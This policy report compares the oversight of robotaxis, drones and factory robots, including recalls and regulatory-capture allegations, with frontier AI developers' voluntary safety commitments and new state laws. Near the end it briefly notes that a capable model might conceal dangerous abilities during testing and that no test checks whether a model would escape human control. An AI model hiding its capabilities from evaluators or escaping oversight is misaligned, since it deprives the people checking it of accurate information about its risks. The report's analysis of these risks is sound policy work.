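The company that applied for an exemption is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year and must meet conditions that NHTSA can tighten, while the company that certified itself has no such limit or conditions. If Tesla's reading of the law stands, few companies will have reason to apply. But this difference is little evidence of which car is safer, because the existing standards do not test how either one drives.

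### Finding a fault and forcing a change

The Waymo and Cruise investigations show that the company usually has the first evidence of a fault. Waymo's monitoring and Cruise's recordings each captured a fault on the day it happened. Waymo's engineers used this evidence, while Cruise's staff left regulators to notice it. In the Tempe case, nobody at Uber was looking for the weakness in the company's own design.

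| Case | First evidence | First official action | Power behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | The fatal crash | Suspension by Arizona's governor after 8 days | Control of testing in the state | Testing in Arizona ended |
| Cruise | Cruise's recordings, same day | California permit suspension after 22 days | Permits | Driverless service never resumed |
| Waymo | Waymo's monitoring and an Atlanta news report | NHTSA investigation after 25 days | Recall | Fix installed after 56 days; further violations |
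| Zoox | The vehicle's design | Review before paid service | Refusal of an exemption | Paid service with a cap and conditions |
| Tesla | The vehicle's design | Audit on the day of launch | Recall, civil penalties | Undecided in early November 2026 |

Voluntary self-assessments revealed none of these problems. Uber had not written one, and the one General Motors published did not indicate how Cruise would behave after a crash. Waymo's internal monitoring was also partly voluntary, but it worked much better, probably because Waymo collected live data from the cars and gave it to a committee that could change the software. A company's published description of its safety process is weak evidence that the process works.

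State officials acted fastest because they could take cars off the road before they had finished investigating. A suspension imposed this early may turn out to be mistaken, but it can be limited to part of a fleet. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, California had the company halve its fleet while the state investigated.

NHTSA has no equivalent quick power over most robotaxis. It could ask Waymo whether it would stop operating during school hours, but to compel the company it would have had to establish a defect or go to court. NHTSA has something close to a permit over Zoox, because it can rewrite the operating conditions of the exemption that Zoox needs for cars without brake pedals. This is NHTSA's strongest control, but it doesn't cover the Waymo cars in the school bus case, which have pedals and steering wheels and therefore need no exemption and carry no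 conditions.

#### Recalls that do not cure the fault

A recall is the main binding tool for a car already on the road, but Tesla's, like Waymo's, left a problem unsolved. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Level 2 system, Autopilot, did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update with more warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query after at least 20 crashes involving cars with the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse that part.

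The manufacturer chooses the remedy, normally without NHTSA's advance approval. It also describes the defect, and may name only one of several causes of a dangerous behaviour. In its recall, Waymo defined the defect as a decision by the software to move out of a bus's way. That description does not cover a car that passes a bus because a remote assistant gave the wrong answer, though this is just as dangerous to a child.

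Checking the remedy then takes a long time. NHTSA opened its query into Waymo almost a year after the company finished installing the fix. Inspectors can confirm a software repair only by seeing how it performs in use, whereas they can check a mechanical repair by looking at it. Later releases may also undo a software repair, just as the August 2025 update turned a harmless feature into a defect.

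NHTSA could shorten the wait by defining software defects by the car's behavior and requiring the company to report how often that behavior still occurs. The agency already asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing the violations by those encounters, before and after 17 November 2025, would show how well the fix worked, and the calculation could be repeated after every major release.

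## Evidence of regulatory capture

People outside NHTSA partly determine how hard it presses a company after a recall. The companies it regulates lobby it, hold most of the data it needs and sometimes employ its officials before or after they serve. Critics therefore often allege regulatory capture, in which an industry acts to steer its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They make the same allegation about the FAA and the committees that write standards. Capture is much harder to prove than industry influence, which is easy to find in all of these bodies.

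### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. His article became the founding text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used that phrase in it. He reasoned that a few producers can organise more easily than many consumers (ProMarket, 2021). If a rule costs ten million buyers $10 each and gives the $100 million to five firms, each firm gains $20 million and has a strong incentive to lobby for the rule, while each buyer loses too little to make fighting it worthwhile.

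Sam Peltzman later softened the theory. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022), a rule can make people safer and still give large firms an advantage over small ones. Its example is drug testing, which established companies can afford much more easily than small innovators.

A second account attributes capture to officials' dependence on companies for technical knowledge. After years of meetings, officials may come to see problems as the industry does, even without bribes or threats. Relying on companies also has benefits, because a lobbyist who wants a weaker rule may bring the data needed to make the rule workable.

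Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars diagnose capture too readily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a lawyer, advising a railway president not to seek repeal of the law regulating railways. Olney expected the regulator to take the railways' side as it grew older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it is evidence only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted it.

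Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in terms that evidence could contradict.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Showing that a company had a motive to influence a rule, or benefited from it, does not prove capture, because almost any rule leaves somebody better off. Carpenter and Moss also require proof of intent, though they concede that this may miss some real cases. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a fresh start, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefits of regulation. Most allegations about driverless cars are of what they call corrosive capture, which weakens rules or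 enforcement, whereas Stigler worried more about rules that keep competitors out.

A workable model of the public interest is fewer injuries per mile for cars, per flight hour for drones and per operating hour for robots. The count includes injuries that safer machines would have prevented if a rule had not delayed them. An allegation of capture is "shown" if good evidence supports all three parts of the test, "plausible" if some evidence supports each part but the harm or the cause remains unproven, and "unsupported" if at least one part has no good evidence.

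### Who writes the standards

Most of the experts who revised the robot standard ISO 10218 came from industry, according to *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, the supplier Servo Dynamics' account of an interview with their leader, Nelson Shea. The industry experts worked for robot makers, installers, accessory suppliers and companies that use robots. Test laboratories and universities also took part, but the account mentions no trade unions. Nelson Shea works for Teradyne Robotics, the parent of the robot maker Universal Robots.

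The claim that industry captured ISO 10218 is unsupported. Industry had as much control over the committee as a critic could expect to find, yet the committee made the standard stricter. Nelson Shea says every robot maker, presumably including her employer's subsidiary, has gaps to close before the old edition lapses. The new requirements could still favour large makers in the way Peltzman described, since small companies have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of the extra safety functions. But there is no evidence that the standard has driven small makers out, or that anyone wrote it to do so.

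Standards bodies have rules to keep any one group from dominating. ASTM, whose drone committee wrote the Remote ID standard, does not let producers outnumber the other voting members of a committee. The usual American guideline for safety standards is stricter and limits any one interest group to a third of the votes. SAE International, which writes many of the standards for automated driving, treats its committee members as individual experts rather than as representatives of their companies.

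These safeguards are weaker than they look. A parcel company that buys drones counts as a user, but it shares the manufacturer's interest in cheap compliance. An SAE member may be formally independent while an employer pays for the member's time and travel. Consumer groups and unions have to cover those costs themselves, so few are likely to take part, whatever the voting rules allow.

There seems to be no study of whether a different balance of members would have made the robot, drone or driving standards safer. Researchers could trace which requirements disappeared between drafts and who had objected to them, but standards bodies seldom publish the necessary drafts and comments. A regulator's review is therefore an important check. The FAA, for example, accepted ASTM's Remote ID standard only with additions.

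### The Drone Advisory Committee

The FAA created its Drone Advisory Committee in 2016 to recommend, by consensus, how to bring drones safely into American airspace. Its chairman was Brian Krzanich, then the head of Intel, which made drones at the time. Much of what is known about the committee's work comes from a lawsuit for its records by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. *Brief for Appellant* (Rotenberg, Butler and Davisson, 2020), written by EPIC's lawyers, gives one side's account but draws on the committee's own documents.

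At the first meeting, the committee's secretary presented a survey of its members. The members ranked privacy second among the public's worries about drones, just behind safety and reliability, but last among their own priorities for regulation. The committee considered forming a subcommittee on privacy but never did.

The FAA's Drone Advisory Committee left most of the detailed work to a subcommittee and three task groups. One of these groups considered how much power states and cities should have over low-flying drones, which matters a great deal to delivery companies. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that this group met in private and included people with a financial stake in the result. The FAA contractor that managed it told members to sign a broad confidentiality agreement. After some members raised concerns, several groups stopped receiving drafts that were supposed to represent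 their positions. The mayor of San Francisco complained to Brian Krzanich, the committee's chairman, about missing agendas and minutes, and about documents that public employees could not sign.

A 2019 court ruling led the FAA to release 652 pages of committee records, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, but the ruling did not cover the task groups' own papers. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021. The majority reasoned that the groups had advised only the committee, never the FAA directly, and that the committee did not automatically approve their work (Justia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Drone Advisory Committee* (2021)). Judge Robert Wilkins dissented and called the result an "easily abusable system", a phrase EPIC quoted when it asked for a rehearing.

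The secrecy is well documented, but the claim that the committee captured FAA policy on privacy fails the second part of the test. The FAA had already declined to include privacy in its main rule for small drones, which it finished in June 2016, three months before the committee first met. The members therefore did not cause the original omission, though they may have helped to keep privacy off the agenda afterward. The available evidence does not support the allegation, although the task groups' unpublished papers would be the place to look for proof.

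### Tesla and the crash-reporting order

The best-known allegation of capture concerns NHTSA's 2025 changes to the Standing General Order on crash reporting. A source quoted by Carrier Management said Tesla executives had discussed with Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, the need to get rid of the order, and had concluded that this would take a change of administration. Musk then spent more than $250 million helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election. In December 2024, Reuters reported that a Trump transition team had recommended scrapping the order. Reuters could not determine whether Musk had a role in the recommendation, and a Trump adviser said it came from outsiders who did not set policy.

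The administration kept the order but narrowed it. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report a Level 2 car's crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) keeps that duty for fully automated cars such as Waymo's. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla could benefit most from new rules* (2025) quotes a financial analyst who called the change "a win for Tesla, a loss for Waymo", and reports that Tesla's shares rose nearly 10 per cent the day after the announcement. NHTSA denied favouring anyone and said a car with no driver needs stronger safety protocols, which is a reasonable ground for treating the two systems differently.

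The size of the benefit to Tesla is easier to check than the motive for the rule change. Gautam (2025), in *Revised Crash Reporting Rules Ease Burden on Tesla*, reports that Tesla had filed 2,030 of the 2,359 Level 2 crash reports since 2021. Of Tesla's reports, 240 would no longer be required, which is about 12 per cent, or roughly 60 crashes a year. NHTSA put the figure lower, at 8 per cent, possibly because it included crashes of fully automated cars in the total. Both percentages are uncertain because companies mostly left the towing field blank.

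The change would have cut Tesla's share of Level 2 reports only from 86 to 84 per cent, even if no other company had any exempt crashes. It therefore saved Tesla more paperwork than any other company but did little to improve Tesla's record relative to theirs.

The new order also removed less safety information than the early headlines suggested. Companies must still report the more serious crashes, such as the two fatal Autopilot crashes Reuters described, into a tractor-trailer and a fire engine. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety replied that minor crashes can give early warning of a fault. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) identifies a larger failing in the order, which does little about companies that underreport their crashes.

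Capture is plausible. Tesla wanted the order eliminated, the president listened to its chief executive, Elon Musk, and the policy changed somewhat in Tesla's favor. But nobody has connected Tesla to the wording of the change, and other carmakers had also complained about the order, so the agency might have trimmed it without Musk's influence.

#### Objections with some merit

Those other carmakers are still complaining. In a May 2026 letter, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) opposed continuing the order in its current form. Its main technical point, that crash rates cannot be calculated from reports that omit mileage, is correct. NHTSA also warns against using the reports to compare carmakers. Tesla gathers crash data in real time, so it probably reports a much larger proportion of its crashes than its rivals do.

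The Alliance also has a point about the burden of reporting. NHTSA expects about 3,700 driver-assistance reports a year, but companies have to examine every crash they hear of to decide whether it qualifies. Between 2018 and 2022 they received about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year, though not all involved cars with these systems. Roughly half of new cars can now be bought with Level 2 steering. Because the reporting duty covers so much of the market, it is reasonable to ask for a formal rulemaking instead of an order.

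The proposed remedies are harder to defend. The Alliance wants to end Level 2 reporting, although adding mileage to the reports would answer its objection. It also wants companies to report a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, instead of 30. A car at 60 mph covers 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30. The shorter window would miss crashes in which the system handed a difficult situation back to the driver just over five seconds before impact.

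### Fewer officials

NHTSA had 675 employees in 2023 and 805 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2025 it laid off 4 per cent of its staff as part of a government-wide cut in probationary workers. Condon (2025), in *Musk’s DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency*, pointed to a conflict of interest because Musk was leading the cuts while the agency was investigating his company. By July, the agency was losing more than a quarter of its remaining staff to buyouts, according to Claims Journal's *US Auto Safety Agency Shedding More Than 25% Of Employees* (2025). That would leave fewer than 600 people, below the 2023 level, to oversee an industry that was putting many more automated cars on the road.

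Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had cut no safety-critical employees. The pattern of departures also weakens the case for capture, because the federal highway and transit agencies, which do not regulate Tesla's cars, lost more than a quarter of their staff too. However, the department as a whole shrank by only about 7 per cent. Musk's interests plausibly contributed to the cuts at NHTSA, but a general drive to shrink the government explains most of them.

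A smaller agency depends more on what companies tell it, whatever the motive for shrinking it. An NHTSA organisation chart from the current administrator's tenure lists the senior legal post for vehicle safety standards as vacant, although the agency is about to write its first standard for automated driving.

The claim that NHTSA has been captured through staff movement is unsupported. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, was its chief counsel and later worked for Apple, according to CBT News. Critics of such moves worry that officials will favour a past or future employer, but Apple had abandoned its car project before Morrison took over, and none of his decisions appears to have helped the company. Staff also move between the agency and universities. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser and persistent critic of Tesla, is a professor of robotics, and Ann Carlson, who signed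 the original crash-reporting order, returned to teaching law.

### Delayed ratings and early exemptions

In September 2025 NHTSA postponed an update to its five-star safety ratings by a year, almost exactly as the industry had requested (Shepardson, *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*). The update would have added four technologies, including automatic braking for pedestrians, to the ratings for the 2026 model year. The Alliance had objected that NHTSA had not yet published its pedestrian test procedures and that very few cars would earn top marks.

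The Alliance clearly influenced the agency, which acted on its request. It is less clear whether the delay harmed the public. Buyers lost a year of better information about pedestrian safety, but engineers cannot reliably design for a test they have not seen. Capture is plausible, though the agency's lateness gave the carmakers a sound argument. If it keeps losing staff, the agency will probably be late again and give them more such arguments.

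A weaker allegation concerns the lighting changes that NHTSA proposed in October 2026. Carter called them conveniently Tesla-specific, claiming that only Tesla has a car without a steering wheel. But Zoox has one too, and Mercedes-Benz has fitted cyan lights to a car with driver controls. Tesla may benefit from the changes, but the claim of capture is unsupported.

Safety groups have a better complaint, which is that NHTSA is removing requirements for brake pedals, wipers and gear selectors before it has any test of how well an automated car drives. Cathy Chase, the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that there is no independent assurance that the technology is ready (*Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era*, 2026). The industry had pressed for these changes and welcomed them. But cars without pedals would still have to stop within the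 same distance as other cars, so dropping the pedal requirement takes away little protection. Capture would become a plausible explanation if the exemptions went through and NHTSA never issued a driving standard.

### Federal and state laws

Carpenter and Moss describe preempting state law as a favourite tool of deregulation. Federal bank regulators used it in the 1990s and early 2000s to stop states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks. The draft SELF DRIVE Act would similarly limit state control over driverless cars, and the industry has lobbied openly for it. At a hearing in January 2026, an Alliance official said national standards would help America lead the world. Brooks objected that companies would not have to submit their safety cases to the government routinely (Smart Cities Dive, 2026), so the bill could displace state oversight without replacing it with regular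 federal checks.

One strict national standard could serve the public better than 50 different state standards. The danger is that federal law could displace state rules before NHTSA has anything ready to replace them. For now the allegation of capture is unsupported, because Congress has not passed the bill. Carpenter and Moss also think deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency, since voters can remove the politicians.

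Companies have also helped shape state laws, sometimes against one another. In 2016 General Motors supported a Michigan bill that, in its early form, would have let only carmakers run driverless taxi networks. Google, whose car project became Waymo, objected, and legislators changed the bill to also allow technology companies that met certain conditions. Of these cases, this is the closest to the capture Stigler had in mind, in which an established industry uses the law to keep out a rival. It was plausibly an attempt at capture, but it largely failed because Google was rich enough to hire its own lobbyists, as a small start-up might not have been.

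### Regulators against the leading firms

Regulators have acted against the largest companies, which would be unlikely if those companies controlled them. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports two months after it loosened the reporting order, and an audit of the Cybercab on the day its passenger service began. *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that Carlson took the second audit as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's school bus recall had worked. *Waymo hits a freeways safety ban in California* (Leggett, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways on safety grounds the same month.

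The crash-reporting order is also still in force, despite years of opposition from Tesla and the carmakers' main trade association. By December 2024, its data had contributed to ten investigations and nine recalls.

This is good evidence against strong capture but weaker evidence against the milder kind, because an investigation does a company little harm unless it leads to further action. Olney advised the railways to keep their regulator because its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and satisfied the public. California's freeway ban is stronger evidence than an open NHTSA investigation because it took away part of Waymo's business.

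### Whether voluntary or binding regimes are more exposed

| Allegation | Move towards industry | Industry's part | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry captured ISO 10218 | None; makers have more duties | Wrote most of it | Unsupported |
| Drone committee captured FAA privacy policy | None; policy was older | Ranked privacy last | Unsupported |
| 2025 reporting changes favoured Tesla | About 12% fewer Tesla reports | Long opposition; link to text unproven | Plausible |
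| Staff cuts protected Tesla | Smaller agency | Musk led early cuts; intent unproven | Plausible |
| Morrison's past employment | None found | None found | Unsupported |
| Delayed safety ratings | One year | Direct request | Plausible |
| Lighting changes written for Tesla | Possible benefit | None found | Unsupported |
| Federal preemption | None yet | Open lobbying | Unsupported so far |
| Michigan taxi law | Mostly reversed before passage | General Motors' support | Plausible |

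None of the allegations has been shown to be true. The test for capture is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think American airline regulation before 1978 comes closest, but even there they find the proof of industry action incomplete.

Most of the plausible cases involve a government agency or a law, but that is a poor measure of whether binding regimes are more prone to capture. A company has no need to capture guidance that it can ignore or a voluntary safeguard that it can drop, as DJI did with its flight blocks. Changes to a binding rule are also easier to see. When NHTSA narrowed the crash-reporting order, journalists and safety groups could count how many reports would disappear.

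Binding rules offer more opportunities for capture than voluntary standards. A company can influence a rule's text and later its enforcement, and can use the rule against competitors, as the early Michigan bill would have allowed. It also has more to gain, because a weak rule binds everyone and may displace stricter state law. Companies can influence a consensus standard mainly while the committee is writing it, and a careful customer can still demand more than the standard requires. But a weak voluntary standard can also hinder a later law, as when carmakers cited the 2016 braking pledge in arguing against the federal rule.

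The risk of capture is probably greatest when a regulator accepts a voluntary consensus standard as a means of complying with a binding rule, because a committee made up mostly of industry members is then in effect writing part of the law. The regulator's own engineers are the main defence against a weak test, and they need enough time and knowledge to reject it. The FAA's planned rule for long-distance drones would rely on this arrangement for collision avoidance. If the FAA required committees to publish their drafts, votes and objections before it accepted a standard, outsiders could at least see which protections had been removed and at whose request.

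## Voluntary commitments by frontier AI developers

In 2023, the US government had no safety regulator for general AI models and began asking their developers for promises. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable of these models, have since signed three sets of commitments. Their record is only a few years long, but it can be compared with that of carmakers, drone makers and robot makers.

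### What the companies promised

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models can and can't do. The last two commitments were to research social risks and to use AI for problems such as climate change. The companies meant to follow all eight until regulation covered the same issues. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their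 commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the list later grew to 20. Under these more demanding commitments, each company would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable, explain what it would do on reaching them, and promise, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would publish this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

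No official inspector checked compliance here either, but anyone could see whether a developer had published a framework. Eight of the 20 signatories had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The compliance rate was therefore 60 per cent, above the 46 per cent of driverless-car developers that published a self-assessment but well below the 100 per cent for the braking pledge. Four developers had earlier agreed to let governments test models before release, but by April 2024 three had not yet given Britain's testers that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

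### What the scorecards measured

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met them. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76 per cent.

The researchers could credit companies only for what they disclosed, and the companies had not promised to disclose most of the relevant information. Companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private, so the very low average score for protecting model weights partly reflects secrecy. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three security measures, which suggests that other companies could have published more.

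Some of the high marks were too easy to get. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of the 16 made no models that produce either. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. Companies seem to have done best at what they had other reasons to do, as the theory predicts for a pledge with only a weak threat of law behind it. Wang and colleagues had no baseline from before the commitments, so they couldn't tell how much the pledge had changed what companies did.

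The Seoul frameworks are easier to judge because they are written documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the text of all 12 against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It did not assess whether companies did what they had written. Most companies promised almost nothing about looking for dangers they had not already thought of, and none scored above 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. Many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" when describing a pause in development.

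The industry's youth explains only part of the low scores, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

The newest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on their practices as well as their documents. Of the eight companies also graded in winter 2025, four received a lower overall grade and only Meta received a higher one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey, so they may have missed credit for unpublished practices.

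| Scorecard | Companies | Method | Overall result | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Mean 53%, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) | Security of model weights, 17% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | 65 weighted criteria | Median 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) | Finding unknown risks, mostly near zero |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | Expert grades on 37 indicators | C+ (Anthropic) to F (xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral) | Existential safety, best grade D+ |

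These percentages can't be combined into a trend, because each scorecard measures something different. None measures harm, and nobody has yet shown that the listed practices prevent accidents.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a third version, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

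Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for its decision to narrow its safety pledge, Firstpost reported. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) also quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

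The first reason is a plain case of the contribution problem. The second is harder to assess because it depends on Anthropic using its position at the frontier to make AI safer than it would otherwise be, and any developer that wanted to keep developing AI could make the same claim.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised safety roadmaps and risk reports every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for external review of these reports and makes some commitments conditional on competitors' actions. Outsiders could learn more from regular reports than they did from an untested promise. But Stelling and colleagues had already warned that when companies measure their risks against one another's, they can all end up with lower standards.

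Critics thought the damage went beyond one company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every such promise worthless. The Future of Life Institute still ranked Anthropic first but urged it to reverse the change. The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their own promises to pause.

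The timing loosely fits the theory's prediction that companies drop costly safeguards when a law becomes less likely. In December 2025 President Trump had signed an order intended to preempt or penalise burdensome state AI laws, as the law firm DWT (2025) explains. But California's law was already taking effect and may have given companies a different reason to promise less.

### From frameworks to law

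California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which makes a vague or modest framework safer for the developer. Anthropic did not cite this incentive as a reason for dropping the pause, but any developer's lawyers would notice it. Stelling and colleagues add that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation.

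New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. For the smallest company the law covers, the maximum fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to outweigh the commercial advantage of releasing a major model early.

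Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can compare what a company does with what it published, which Stelling and colleagues could not do. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the reliability of these audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor.

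The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect society at large. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which is voluntary in the same way as ASTM's Remote ID standard for drones. The code requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework and, unlike SB 53, sets criteria for its contents, which leaves companies less freedom to set themselves easy requirements. However, the strictest legal regime has not yet produced the best scores. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the July index.

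According to GovAI, the American and European laws built on company frameworks. This is the best evidence that the voluntary period was useful. Legislators could borrow a type of document that companies already knew how to produce, although its vagueness carried over into the laws.

### A voluntary framework backed by export controls

*What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) describes the order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary process for developers of the most advanced models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

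Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against models that Anthropic had already released. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a more restricted model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and could not restore them until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). OpenAI then agreed, under government pressure, to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted users at first. It opened the model to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026).

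In August the administration reportedly completed the framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". That seems right after June, since a developer that declines to take part can expect the government to have other ways to stop it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) objects that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

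The government acted faster against Anthropic than NHTSA did against Waymo over school buses, and unlike NHTSA, it got the product off the market. But a developer can't design a model to meet criteria it can't read, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat rival companies alike. California publishes the conditions for its driverless car permits, so a company that loses its permit at least knows which conditions it is accused of breaking.

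#### The September accord

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a third set of commitments at the White House. These cover internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review compliance. The accord followed a breach at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, which led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. Companies with no part in the breach also signed, as the theory predicts they would after a notorious accident. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it came with no means of enforcement, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

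Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The companies have since accepted deadlines, a feature that helped the braking pledge. Under the terms they accepted in December, each must form a safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. It will be easy to count how many companies have hired an auditor, but not to tell from that number what the auditors found.

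### Frontier AI compared with cars, drones and robots

| Condition | Cars | Drones | Factory robots | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed tests | For braking; not yet for automated driving | For Remote ID; collision avoidance unsettled | For stopping, force and guarding | For some behaviours; none for loss of control |
| Visible failures | Crashes, often without mileage | Mostly sightings | Injuries, rarely as rates | Some incidents; dangerous abilities can stay hidden |
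| Who bears the loss | Operators, drivers and other road users | Mostly people other than the pilot | Workers and, through insurance, employers | Often third parties; liability unsettled |
| Number of firms | 20 in the braking pledge; 59 ADS developers | One dominant maker, very many pilots | Few arm makers, thousands of installers | About nine leading developers |
| Speed of change | Slow for hardware, fast for software | Fast | Slow | Very fast |
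| Recall | Yes, though some fixes fail | Makers can update software | Repairs on site | Hosted models yes; downloaded copies no |

The lack of agreed tests is probably the most important difference. Carmakers could promise automatic braking because everyone accepted a pass-or-fail track test. On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents the index as a first step. The index could support a pledge about refusals, but it doesn't test whether a model would escape human control while working on its own. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a capable model might conceal dangerous abilities during a test.

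AI failures are also harder to count than car crashes. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a police report, whereas a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until someone uses it. The failures that worry people most have never happened, so there is no rate to measure. By the same arithmetic as for robotaxi deaths, if the yearly risk were constant, three years without a catastrophe would rule out only a rate above about one a year, with 95 per cent confidence. AI models change too quickly to assume a constant risk, so a quiet period shows even less than this.

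Who pays for harm is less clear for AI models than for robotaxis or factory robots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty over whether AI developers or their customers should be responsible for harm. Lawsuits may settle some of this. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and the plaintiffs in the Hugging Face case argue that OpenAI cannot escape liability by showing that its system acted autonomously. Even clear liability would only weakly deter the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

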